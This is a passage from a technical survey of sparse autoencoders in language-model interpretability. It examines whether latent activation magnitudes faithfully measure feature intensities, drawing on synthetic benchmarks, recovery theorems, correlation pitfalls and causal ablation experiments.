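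For a curved path, researchers can find the value of the quantity by averaging the activation vectors at known values and checking which average is closest in direction to the decoded vector. The length of the decoded vector gives the intensity. For example, on a circle with eight latents, a point at radius 2 halfway between two neighboring latents produces an output of 1.08 from each. These outputs sum to 2.16, but the decoded vector has the correct length of 2.

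Decoding can't restore anything that the encoder set to zero. An alternative is to project the original activation vector onto a subspace, using the group's decoder directions only to define that subspace. Of the methods that Bhalla and colleagues compared, this recovered the shapes of the curves most faithfully, but it also lets in interference from every other feature that overlaps with the subspace. If the interference is equally strong in all directions, its typical length in six dimensions is about 2.4 times its typical length in one. Gurnee and colleagues thought the risk acceptable for the character count, because the model uses that subspace on so many tokens that other features are less likely to share it. They warn against assuming the same of other groups.

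## Tests against planted feature intensities

Nobody knows the true intensities in a language model, so researchers can check magnitudes directly only on artificial data. They choose a unit-length direction $\mathbf{w}_i$ for each feature, decide for each sample which features are present and how strongly, and add everything up:

$$\mathbf{x}=\sum_i b_i\,c_i\,\mathbf{w}_i$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, and $c_i$ is its planted intensity. The researchers then train an SAE on the sums alone, match its latents to the planted features, and see how well the two agree.

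Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested SAEs this way in 2022, in the interim report that led to the first SAEs for language models. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) still use that report's score, the cosine similarity between each planted direction and the nearest latent's decoder direction. They point out that synthetic tests have typically used only about 2 latents per dimension, while SAEs for language models often use 32 to 256.

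### Scores that overlook magnitude

Cosine similarity compares two directions and ignores their lengths, so it can't detect a wrong magnitude. The "mean correlation coefficient" in *SynthSAEBench* has the same limitation because, despite its name, it averages cosine similarities between latents and planted features rather than correlating outputs with intensities. It matches latents to features one to one, choosing the pairs that give the highest total cosine similarity.

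Cosines should also be compared with what chance would produce. With 16,000 random latents in 768 dimensions, the best match for any given feature would have a cosine of about 0.15.

F1 measures how well a latent detects the presence of its feature, regardless of the feature's magnitude. It combines precision, the share of the latent's activations on which the feature is present, with recall, the share of the feature's appearances that the latent detects. An output of 0.1 counts as the same detection as an output of 10.

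Explained variance depends on feature magnitudes, but also on feature directions and on which features are active. An SAE that got the directions and active features exactly right but halved every magnitude would still explain about 75% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs explained 67% to 73% while recovering almost none of the right directions.

### Scores that grade magnitude

To grade magnitude, we can take the inputs on which a feature is present and its latent is active, and fit a straight line to the latent's output $a$ as a function of the planted intensity $g$:

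$$a\approx\alpha+\beta g$$

A perfect latent has a slope $\beta$ of 1 and an intercept $\alpha$ of 0. A slope below 1 means the latent understates differences in intensity, and a negative intercept means it subtracts a constant amount from every reading, as an L1 penalty does. Putting the planted intensity on the horizontal axis avoids regression dilution because the planted intensity contains no noise.

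Rank correlation compares the order of the outputs with the order of the intensities and equals 1 if they agree completely. The error given correct support is the mean squared difference between $a$ and $g$ on the same inputs. It includes every kind of magnitude error but not misses or false alarms.

Suppose a latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with its feature's direction. The feature is present in six of 100 test inputs, at intensities of 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The latent outputs zero at the two lowest intensities and 0.3, 1.1, 2.9 and 2.7 at the other four. It is also wrongly active on one input without the feature. The table includes the results of halving all the latent's outputs.

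| Score | Original latent | Outputs halved |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Rank correlation | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Slope | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Intercept | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Squared error given correct support | 0.75 | 3.06 |

The halving doesn't change the cosine, F1 or rank correlation, but the slope and intercept reveal it. They also show that the original latent's main fault is subtracting about 0.5. The rank correlation is below 1 because the latent puts the two strongest instances in the wrong order, which no rescaling or shift can correct.

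These scores count a faint instance only if the latent is active on it, and near the threshold that happens mostly when interference has pushed the reading up. The faint instances that are counted therefore tend to have readings that are too high, which flattens the fitted line. Fitting only to instances well above the threshold avoids most of this problem.

### SynthSAEBench

In February 2026, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released *SynthSAEBench*, which has 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions. Each sample contains 34 of these features on average. Their target frequencies range from 0.05% to 40%.

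The generator draws one random number per feature from a correlated normal distribution, so the features don't appear independently. A feature is present if its number exceeds a cutoff set by its frequency. About two thirds of the features also belong to 128 trees. In these, a child can be present only if its parent is, and at most one child of each parent can be present at a time. For example, "dog" and "bird" could be children of "animal".

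The generator draws each feature's intensity from a normal distribution, with an average (between 4 and 5) and spread specific to that feature, and sets negative values to zero. It then multiplies a child feature's intensity by the ratio of its parent's intensity to the parent's average, so a strong "animal" tends to come with a strong "dog".

However, the variation in intensity is small. For a feature outside the trees, the typical standard deviation is about 0.6, or 13% of the average intensity. A latent that output the feature's average intensity whenever the feature was present would have a mean squared error of only about 2% of the mean squared intensity. Interference is larger than this variation. The activation vectors have an average length of 28, so a reading along a random direction has a standard deviation of about $28/\sqrt{768}$, or 1.

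Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained L1, BatchTopK, Matryoshka, JumpReLU and matching-pursuit SAEs, each with 4,096 latents, on 200 million samples. They varied L0 from 15 to 45 and repeated each setting with five random seeds. They didn't include ordinary TopK or gated SAEs.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best directions and the best F1, which peaked at about 0.88, but they reconstructed poorly. Matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed best but had poor directions and poor F1. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs scored similarly on every metric. Raising L0 improved recall but lowered precision in all of them.

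For comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained logistic regressions on the true labels of the 4,096 most common features, which reached an average F1 of 0.974. The activation vectors therefore contain enough information for a linear detector trained on labels to do much better than any of the SAEs. They didn't train a similar regression to predict intensities, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate a linear encoder's magnitudes could be.

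Another experiment shows that reconstruction can improve while feature recovery gets worse. Reducing the number of dimensions increased interference and lowered explained variance for every SAE except matching pursuit. The matching pursuit SAE's explained variance rose, but its directions and F1 got worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that it was using chance overlaps between directions to fit the inputs.

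Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the spread of the intensities, setting the standard deviation to values between 0.5 and 10 for all features at once. A larger spread improved the directions but lowered F1, because faint instances were hard to distinguish from interference. L1-trained SAEs had the best directions of all when the spread was largest, and they don't know why.

The fall in F1 may be partly an artefact of how *SynthSAEBench* defines a feature's presence. With a mean of 4 to 5 and a standard deviation of 10, about a third of the draws are negative and become zero. These still count as appearances of the feature, so even a perfect latent would have a recall of about two thirds and an F1 of about 0.8.

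None of the benchmark's scores measure how accurately an SAE recovers feature magnitudes, even though the intensities vary and their true values are available from the generator. Matryoshka SAEs could have the best directions and support and still overestimate the magnitudes of their more general latents, as we would expect from the nested loss.

### Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues used a smaller but more crowded set-up, with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Features appeared independently, with 20 present on average. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data.

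The tests used two versions of the data, "constant" and "variable", which differ in how often features appear. In the constant version, every feature is present in 0.625% of samples, while in the variable version, frequencies range from about 6% down to about 0.0003%. Feature intensities follow the same log-normal distribution in both, with a median of 1.

In the constant version, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 planted directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to its fixed number of active latents per input, which limits the other solutions that training can find.

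In the variable version, all four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

Korznikov and colleagues didn't score magnitudes. In the constant version, TopK recovered directions almost perfectly, but its magnitudes were probably much worse. With 20 features present in 100 dimensions, interference on a reading has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{20/100}$, or 0.45, almost half the median intensity. On a typical input, about 40 absent features would have a raw reading above 1, twice the number of features present. A trained encoder can cancel only part of this interference.

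The same paper also tests SAEs trained on real activations, some with random, frozen decoder directions. On Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 160, a BatchTopK SAE explained 85% of the variance after normal training and 57% with a frozen random decoder. In a third version, each decoder direction could change during training, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point had to stay at 0.8 or above. This SAE explained 79% of the variance, and its latents scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 after normal training. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores aren't enough to establish that an SAE has learned real features.

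The third version is less random than it sounds. If a feature $\mathbf{w}$ is perpendicular to a latent's starting direction $\mathbf{u}$, the direction $0.8\mathbf{u}+0.6\mathbf{w}$ satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. The encoder can also learn, so the latent's output could follow the feature closely. The output's magnitude would still be wrong, because the output that best reconstructs the feature along that direction is 0.6 times the feature's intensity. Such a latent could do well on tests of interpretability and detection, which mostly depend on whether it activates on the right inputs.

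The headline comparison also understates how often normally trained SAEs did better. They explained significantly more variance in all 30 of the paper's statistical comparisons and were significantly better at detecting concepts from a single latent in 21.

### What the recovery theorems prove

Several theoretical papers from 2025 study when an SAE must recover the planted features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant to magnitudes because it requires the latents' outputs to equal the planted intensities, though the latents may be in a different order and there may be extra ones that stay at zero.

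One proof applies to an SAE without biases or a sparsity penalty, whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder. Each feature is independently absent with probability $S$, and its intensity when present can follow any positive distribution. The proof shows that as $S$ approaches 1, an SAE with enough latents has an optimal solution that recovers every intensity exactly. If the SAE has exactly as many latents as features, that solution is unique apart from the order of the latents.

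The theorem works because extreme sparsity leaves almost no inputs with two features at once, so features rarely interfere. This condition is hard to meet. Even with 200 features and $S=0.999$, where an input contains 0.2 features on average, about 10% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. The benchmarks above have many more features per input (20 and 34).

The theorem also assumes that no two feature directions have a positive cosine. Otherwise, a feature appearing alone would activate the latents of its neighbours. But at most $2n$ directions can satisfy this assumption in $n$ dimensions, which is 1,536 in 768 dimensions and 200 in 100. Both benchmarks have many more features than that.

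Cui and colleagues give a small example of what goes wrong when features appear together. Three features have intensities of 0.5, 1 and 0.8, and the last two have exactly opposite directions. The activation vector therefore contains only the difference between those two, along with the first feature, and the latents output 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strongest feature now looks weaker than the first. They call this feature shrinking, although no sparsity penalty causes it. A better encoder couldn't help, because intensities of 0.2 and 0 for the last two features would produce the same vector.

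Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, allow separate encoder and decoder weights. They replace the true loss with an approximate one that considers each feature on its own:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}}=\sum_d M_d\,\|\mathbf{w}_d-\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{w}_d)\|^2$$

Here $\sigma$ is the activation function, and $M_d$ is the probability that feature $d$ appears alone multiplied by its mean squared intensity when present. The intensity distribution affects the loss only through the weight $M_d$. Stronger features count for more, but whether an SAE can reach zero loss doesn't depend on their strength.

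Factoring the intensity out of the norm in this way requires an activation function whose output doubles when its input doubles. ReLU and TopK have this property, but JumpReLU doesn't, because it sets a feature below the threshold to zero, and doubling the feature's intensity may lift it above the threshold. Tang and colleagues include JumpReLU in their framework, but their formula can't describe its effect on faint instances.

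The approximate loss is provably zero exactly when every feature is reconstructed correctly on its own. When there are more latents than features, many solutions satisfy this condition, and some recover no features. Training can also provably get stuck at worse solutions. In one example, two perpendicular features both activate the same latent, which outputs 1 for either of them, while the other latent is dead. The active latent's magnitude would be correct in a sense, but nobody could tell which feature it measured.

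The approximation is good only when features are very rare. For $n$ features, Tang and colleagues bound its error by $n^2C(1-S)^2$, where $C$ is the largest possible squared error on any input, and they assume that $1-S$ is at most $1/n$. At that limit, with one active feature per input on average, the bound equals $C$ and is therefore uninformative. Their benchmark has 1,000 features and $S=0.99$, or about ten active features per input, so the theorem does not cover it.

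*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves a positive result about a training method rather than the loss. The method adjusts each latent's bias during training so that the latent is active often enough but not too often. Under specific conditions, it recovers the direction of every feature in data from a statistical model with sparse, non-negative intensities. Even with perfect directions, the biases that keep latents sparse could still distort the magnitudes.

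### How closely planted data resemble real activations

The results depend heavily on the data. On Tang and colleagues' benchmark, BatchTopK recovered 85% of the directions (cosine above 0.95), about the same as TopK. On Korznikov and colleagues' data, BatchTopK recovered almost none, while TopK recovered nearly all. The table compares the set-ups. Its interference column roughly estimates the size of the interference relative to a typical intensity, using $\sqrt{s/n}$ for $s$ active features in $n$ dimensions and assuming random directions.

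| Data | Features | Dimensions | Active on average | Interference | Planted intensities | Magnitudes scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SynthSAEBench* | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 0.21 | normal, cut off at zero | no |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 0.45 | log-normal | no |
| Tang and colleagues | 1,000 | 768 | 10 | 0.11 | shifted exponential | no |
| Cui and colleagues | 200 | 20 | varied | varied | uniform from 0 to 1 | as one pooled error |

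BatchTopK did well where interference was low but badly where it was high. Interference may explain the difference, but Tang and colleagues also used 16 latents per feature instead of one, and they optimised the planted directions rather than choosing them at random. JumpReLU failed even on Tang and colleagues' easier data, where its average best cosine was 0.24, not far above chance. But it did about as well as BatchTopK in *SynthSAEBench*, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had tuned its settings for synthetic data.

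Rankings can reverse on the same data. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four SAEs on *SynthSAEBench* and found that Matryoshka had the worst directions, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found it had the best. The conditions probably differed. Korznikov and colleagues report an average best cosine of 0.825 for TopK with $k=100$. If that average covers all 16,384 features, an SAE with 4,096 latents couldn't have reached it, because each latent can align closely with only one of several nearly perpendicular features.

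Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound on difficulty, since an SAE that fails when every feature is a direction is unlikely to work on a real model. Korznikov and colleagues similarly argue that adding realistic correlations to their data would only make recovery harder. Both arguments assume that the synthetic data aren't harder than real activations in some other way. That assumption may be wrong, because random directions can interfere more than learned ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features, strength of correlation or amount of overlap.

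Correlation and hierarchy matter for magnitudes because they make latents more likely to mix features and to absorb general features into specific ones. Only *SynthSAEBench* includes both, but its intensities vary the least. A real feature may have many faint instances and a few very strong ones. With such heavy-tailed data, many more instances would fall near the threshold, and the few strong ones would dominate both explained variance and any regression line.

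All the features in these data sets are directions, so the tests don't cover features such as the circle for days of the week. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add curved features later but expect that SAEs will be difficult to evaluate on them. For a circle, a researcher would have to decode a group of latents before comparing the result with the planted intensity.

### A test that would grade magnitudes

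A few studies have compared SAE magnitudes with planted intensities. Cui and colleagues report the squared error for ReLU SAEs, both over all features and over only those present, but neither figure distinguishes missed features from wrong magnitudes. O'Neill and colleagues and Choi and colleagues used correlations, which are unaffected by errors of scale. The most direct test is Wieciech and colleagues' correction factor for individual axes, but their data had little interference and no correlated features. None of these studies reports slope, intercept, ordering and support separately on data with realistic complications.

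The generator behind *SynthSAEBench* could supply the data with few changes. It always draws intensities from a normal distribution cut off at zero, but a study could use an optional later step to transform them into log-normal intensities with narrow, medium and wide spreads. Keeping the original draws well above zero would avoid accidental zeros. A first round should plant 4,096 features and train SAEs with 4,096 latents, so that every feature can have its own latent. Later rounds could add correlation, hierarchy and missing latents one at a time.

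After training, the study would scale every decoder direction to length one and match latents to features by direction. It would report how many features had a match with a cosine above 0.9, and calculate the slope, intercept, rank correlation and error given correct support for each such match. It would report the average and spread of these scores across latents.

Correlated features can distort the slope. Suppose a latent outputs its own feature's intensity plus 0.3 times the parent feature's, and the two intensities are always equal. The regression gives a slope of 1.3, although the latent responds to its own feature at the correct rate. Varying only that feature's planted intensity within a sample, and recording the latent's output at each value, would separate the two effects. The resulting curve would have a slope of 1, and the difference between the two slopes would measure the parent's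 contribution.

Three comparisons would put the results in context. A latent that outputs its feature's average intensity whenever it is active shows how good the scores can look without measuring intensity. A linear regression trained on the planted intensities shows roughly what a linear encoder could achieve. Solving for the magnitudes, given the true feature directions and which features are active, shows how much is recoverable in principle.

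Such a study could test predictions from the earlier calculations. Latents trained with L1 should have intercepts below zero, gated and JumpReLU latents should have intercepts near zero on strong instances, and the general latents of a Matryoshka SAE should have slopes above 1 if their features overlap with more specific ones. The study would need only modest compute. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso needed 15 to 20 minutes on one GPU to train an SAE with 4,096 latents. At that rate, training six encoders at five levels of L0, with three spreads of intensity and five random seeds, would take at most 150 GPU hours.

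## Whether latent magnitudes track the model's own intensities

For language models, researchers use three substitutes for planted intensities. Some compare a latent's magnitude with an external scale, such as human ratings of how positive a text is. Others test whether a reader can predict the latent's magnitudes from a written description of what it responds to. Others remove the latent's contribution and measure how much the model's output changes.

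Comparing a latent's magnitudes with external ratings can test their order but not their size, because a rating of 6 doesn't correspond to any particular length in activation space. A mismatch could also mean either that the latent is inaccurate or that the model doesn't represent the quantity as an intensity at all. An explanation of the latent can show that its magnitude varies in a way people can describe. Removing the latent comes closest to testing the model's own intensity, because it is the only one of these tests that involves the later layers.

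### Human ratings and linear probes

*AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) recorded the outputs of all of an SAE's latents on 13,915 English words and 11,310 Chinese words. The study used these outputs to train LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees, to predict human ratings of how pleasant and how arousing each word is.

Even a perfect prediction would reveal little about any one latent's magnitude. A decision tree splits on whether a latent's output is above some cutoff, and if the cutoff is near zero, the tree uses only whether the latent is active. With thousands of latents, the pattern of which ones are active could be enough to encode a fine-grained scale.

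It is hard to find a study that compares a single latent's magnitude with a graded human judgement on the tokens where the latent is active, so there is little direct evidence either way on whether the two agree.

When a latent fails to track a quantity, a linear probe trained on the same quantity can help explain why. If the probe also fails, the model may not represent the quantity linearly. If the probe succeeds, the model's activations contain the information but the latent doesn't capture it.

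*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports a probe trained on a neutrino physics model's 256-dimensional activations to predict the error in a neutrino's estimated direction. The probe scored 0.925 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. No single SAE latent passed the study's validation checks for this error. The SAE therefore failed to supply a latent for the quantity, which left no magnitude to grade. The probe also had the advantages of using labels and combining all 256 dimensions. Similarly, a linear probe did well on the character counts described earlier, although no single latent covered the whole range.

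Standard benchmarks don't test whether latent magnitudes track the model's own intensities, because they use yes-or-no labels. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), one common benchmark has five such tasks and another has 113, with questions like whether a text is in French. A latent could score perfectly on all of them even if its magnitude didn't reflect degree.

### Correlations that come from zeros

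Zeros alone can produce a high correlation with human ratings, as they can with planted intensities. Suppose people rate eight texts for positive sentiment. Four of the texts are neutral, and two latents are both inactive on them.

| Text | Rating | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four neutral texts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mildly positive | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Positive | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| Very positive | 8 | 4 | 7 |
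| Ecstatic | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| **Correlation, all texts** | | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| **Correlation, active texts only** | | 0 | −1 |

Latent A doesn't separate mild from ecstatic texts, and latent B ranks them in reverse order. Both still correlate above 0.9 with the ratings because they separate neutral texts from positive ones.

The correct test uses only the tokens on which the latent is active. For each latent, it calculates the rank correlation between activations and ratings on texts that were not used to choose that latent. Leaving out the inactive tokens narrows the range of ratings, which lowers even a genuine correlation, so a linear probe should be scored on the same tokens for comparison. Another useful control is to shuffle the latent's non-zero activations among its active tokens and leave the zeros in place. If the shuffled activations predict the rating as well as the originals, the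 magnitudes add no information about the rating beyond whether the latent is active.

The same applies to comparisons between models. *SharedSAE* (2026) trains one dictionary for four language models and correlates each latent's outputs on matching tokens, because two models could activate the same latents with unrelated magnitudes. A correlation can rule this out only if it excludes tokens on which the latent is inactive in both models.

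### Predicting magnitudes from an explanation

In the earlier test by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, Gemini Flash explained latents and then predicted their outputs, for 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. It made its predictions on the same text it had used to write the explanations, although it couldn't see the true outputs while predicting. A good score may therefore reflect a description that fits only those passages. A JumpReLU SAE with random weights scored much worse than the trained ones, but its average correlation was clearly above zero. The correlations also covered every token in each passage, so Gemini Flash could score well by identifying the active tokens and predicting the same value for all of them.

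Many later tests use a simpler question: whether a latent is active at all. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) showed a language model 50 active and 50 randomly chosen inactive passages per latent and asked it only whether the latent was active in each. They sampled the active passages from across the latent's range, but the score doesn't assess the magnitudes.

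One of their examples shows how an explanation can fail at low magnitudes. A latent for the small model SmolLM2-135M was active on documentation inside Python code in the top 70% of its range, and on a variety of ordinary text below that. A higher output is better evidence that the text is code documentation, but it doesn't mean the text is documentation to a greater degree.

### Whether two SAEs agree on the strongest token

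If two SAEs trained on the same layer both measure a feature's intensity, their latents for that feature should peak on the same token. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) tested this on Gemma Scope SAEs by matching latents with similar decoder directions. Among pairs with a cosine above 0.9, the two latents peaked on the same token in only 60% of cases in one comparison and 52% in another. Among pairs with a cosine between 0.5 and 0.6, they did so in about 11%.

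These rates are far above chance, since latents in the released SAEs were typically active on dozens to hundreds of tokens. But when two SAEs rank different tokens highest for the same feature, at least one has the order wrong. The top tokens may be so nearly tied that a tiny error would change which one ranks first. A rank correlation over all the tokens on which both latents are active would show whether the two SAEs also order the other tokens differently.

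### Removing a latent's contribution

The causal test subtracts a latent's contribution from the activation vector and runs the rest of the model. If $F$ is some measure of the output, the effect of removing a latent with magnitude $a$ and direction $\mathbf{d}$ is

$$\Delta=F(\mathbf{x})-F(\mathbf{x}-a\mathbf{d}).$$

If the model treats twice the magnitude as twice the intensity, $\Delta$ should double when $a$ doubles.

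*PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks that solve equations from physics, in which the output is a linear function of the layer under study. Removing a latent with magnitude $a$ must therefore change the output by exactly $a$ times a constant. This would hold for any direction and any value of $a$, including a wrong one, so it doesn't show that $a$ matches the feature's intensity. Suppose a feature has intensities of 2 and 4, and shrinkage lowers the latent's magnitudes to 1.5 and 3.5. Removing the latent still changes the output in proportion to its magnitude, but leaves 0.5 of the feature behind each time.

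So proportionality tests how later layers respond along a direction, and it can't detect shrinkage by itself. To detect shrinkage, one could compare each input with a matched input that lacks the feature, and find what multiple of the latent's magnitude must be removed from the first to produce the same output as the second. If the latent's magnitude is accurate, this multiple should be 1. In the example, it is 1.33 for the weaker instance and 1.14 for the stronger one.

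Most experiments compare a latent's presence with its absence. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined ten latents in layer 9 of GPT-2 that each respond to a particular name. The model's task was to complete sentences with the name of the person receiving something. When a latent's name was the answer, its output was 28 to 48 units higher, and removing it lowered the correct name's logit (the score that the model converts into a probability) by an average of 0.67 relative to the wrong name's. Removing it had almost no effect otherwise. If the effect is proportional to the output, each unit adds roughly 0.02 logits and an output of 40 should matter twice as much as an output of 20, but an average effect can't show whether it is proportional.

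Noël comes closest to testing this within individual latents. He trained six TopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and removed each of 200 latents at up to six tokens, chosen from those where it was most active. Differences between tokens for the same latent accounted for 67.4% of the variation in effect size. Magnitude, its rank among the latent's measured tokens and the token's position in the text together explained only 0.5% of this variation.

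This is evidence that context matters much more than magnitude among a latent's strongest activations. It is weaker evidence against the effect being proportional to magnitude, because the strongest activations may have had similar magnitudes. Also, if the effects had first been divided by the length of the removed vector, as Noël recommends for comparisons, the division would have removed any proportional relationship with magnitude.

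The expected relationship between a latent's magnitude and its effect also depends on how the effect is measured. Noël measured the change in next-token probabilities by KL divergence, which grows with the square of a small change in the logits. If doubling a latent's magnitude doubles its effect on the logits, the KL divergence roughly quadruples, so it should not be expected to grow linearly with magnitude even when the effect on the logits does.

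*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) provides indirect evidence across more models. For a small intervention, the effect of removing a latent is approximately its magnitude times the gradient (the output's sensitivity per unit). The average effect over many prompts is then

$$E[a\,g]=E[a]\,E[g]+\mathrm{Cov}(a,g),$$

where $g$ is the gradient. If every unit had the same effect on every prompt, the covariance would be zero. Take two prompts with magnitudes of 1 and 3 and gradients of 3 and 1. Both removals have an effect of 3, although one magnitude is three times the other. The product of the averages is 4, and the covariance is −1.

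The covariance term was larger than the other term in 52% of 46 estimates for GPT-2, 39% of 457 for Gemma-2-9B and 17% of 23 for Llama-3.1-8B. Including the covariance term reversed the sign of the predicted effect in up to 26% of cases. The effect of a unit of magnitude therefore isn't the same everywhere. But some groups had as few as three prompts, and a latent's gradient can vary with its context, so these figures don't establish how the effect changes with magnitude when the context stays the same.

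### Normalisation and shared credit

Even a perfect SAE could fail the causal test, because most language models normalise the activation vector before each attention or MLP block, dividing it by roughly its own length. A magnitude of 2 is a fifth of the length of a vector of length 10 but only a twentieth of a vector of length 40, so later layers receive four times as much of the feature from the shorter vector. Dividing each magnitude by the length of its activation vector before testing proportionality would correct for this. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* rescales the inputs to its SAEs, so their magnitudes are already in similar units.

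Removing a latent also changes the normalisation. Suppose a latent contributes 3 to an activation vector and everything else contributes 4 in a perpendicular direction, for a total length of 5. After normalisation to unit length, the rest has a length of $4/5=0.8$. If we remove the latent, the rest has a length of 1, so every other feature becomes 25% stronger in the layers that follow. Part of the measured effect then comes from this rescaling of the other features. Researchers can avoid this by holding the normalisation factor at its original value during the intervention.

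Overlapping latents cause a different problem. If two latents with nearly the same direction each supply half of a feature, removing one takes away only half the feature's effect. Latents can also cancel parts of each other. In the opening example of two tilted latents, each at 60° to the true direction, removing one leaves half the original vector plus a sideways component 87% as long as the original.

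*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found signs of this cancellation in real models, where very large values in a few dimensions cause one direction to dominate the activations. The study ranked the latents of TopK SAEs by how much removing each one raised the language model's loss. For the top 50, it then removed only the part of each latent's contribution outside the dominant direction. This reproduced 88% to 100% of the average increase in loss from full removal across GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B. Most of the damage seems to come from disrupting the cancellation between latents outside that direction. The damage could grow with a latent's magnitude even though that magnitude measures no feature of the model.

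These latents were also unstable. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in an SAE trained from a different random start. Adding an L1 penalty to the TopK loss raised the share with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction changed by less than 1%. The penalty that causes shrinkage can therefore also help determine how the reconstruction is divided among latents.

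### Latents that can only be on or off

If magnitudes add little, an SAE should work almost as well when its latents can only be on or off. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues that researchers who explain when a latent is active must also either explain how strongly it activates or claim that the strength doesn't matter. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which uses SAEs to measure concepts in text, ignores magnitude by default and calls it "not a well-understood or highly interpretable quantitative property", but doesn't test this judgement.

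Quirke and colleagues tested the idea by training TopK SAEs whose active latents always output 1. They did the same with skip-transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input and add a linear path between the two. On SmolLM2-135M, the binary versions reconstructed less accurately than the standard ones and raised the language model's loss more when inserted into it. The continuous magnitudes therefore carried information that mattered for predicting the next token.

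This doesn't prove that each magnitude measured its own feature's intensity. Quirke and colleagues worried that the exact values of continuous latents could carry unrelated information, which would also reduce the loss. Forcing the latents to be binary seemed to move this information elsewhere. Some binary latents became active on more than half of all tokens and were hard to interpret, while no continuous latent in the same comparison was active on more than 10%. Binary latents had better interpretability scores on average, but this advantage disappeared when the average gave more weight to latents that were active more often. In a single run on the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, binary latents scored higher on both averages.

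Binary latents also did well at detecting concepts. The table gives scores for classifying text using a few latents from each skip-transcoder on SmolLM2-135M, before and after fine-tuning to preserve the language model's predictions.

| Layer | Continuous | Binary | Continuous, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
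| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

Quirke and colleagues' results show binary latents ahead at three of the four layers even before fine-tuning, although their text says binary latents were better only afterwards. How strongly a latent activates seems to add little on these tasks, which is unsurprising because the labels are again yes or no.

All of these binary latents came from new training, which can change their directions and the inputs on which they are active. A more direct test would take an existing SAE and replace each latent's non-zero outputs with their average, leaving its zeros alone. The expected cost depends on how much the intensities vary. If a feature has an average intensity of $\mu$ when present and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and its latent is otherwise perfect, the replacement loses a share

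$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2}$$

of its average squared contribution. The loss is small for intensities that vary as little as those in *SynthSAEBench*, but it reaches 20% when $\sigma$ is half of $\mu$. The increase in the language model's own loss would show whether the model uses the variation.

Published results of this test on SAEs for language models are hard to find, and the nearest evidence comes from other kinds of network. *SPARLING* (2023) trained a network with a very sparse internal layer and found that rounding its non-zero activations to 16 levels reduced accuracy by no more than about 0.1%. Sixteen levels are much coarser than a continuous output, but they still preserve a good deal of information about how strong each activation is.

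### SAEs trained on the model's output

An SAE can be trained to preserve the model's output instead of reproducing its activations. Braun and colleagues proposed such SAEs in 2024. In 2025, Karvonen proposed a short fine-tuning stage that reduces the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions from the reconstructed activations.

This could give magnitudes a different meaning, because training on a later layer's output moves them towards what that layer receives. Take the earlier example of two features at intensity 1 whose directions have a cosine of 0.5, and suppose the SAE has a latent only for the first. That latent reconstructs the activation best by outputting 1.5, since it can cover part of the missing feature. Now suppose the next layer contains one neuron, whose weights read the first feature and cancel the second. The neuron receives 1 from the original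 activation, so a latent trained on the neuron's output should also output 1. If the neuron's weights instead point along the first feature, the neuron receives 1.5, and the latent should output 1.5.

The disadvantage is that the output may not determine the magnitude. If the neuron's response stops rising once the intensity reaches 2, a latent can output 2 for intensities of 3 and 5 without changing anything downstream. At the model's last layer, normalisation leaves the magnitudes even less constrained. Doubling every latent's output and the decoder bias doubles the reconstruction, but normalisation undoes this before the model computes its predictions. A loss that depended only on those predictions couldn't determine the overall scale of the magnitudes, even if every decoder direction had length one.

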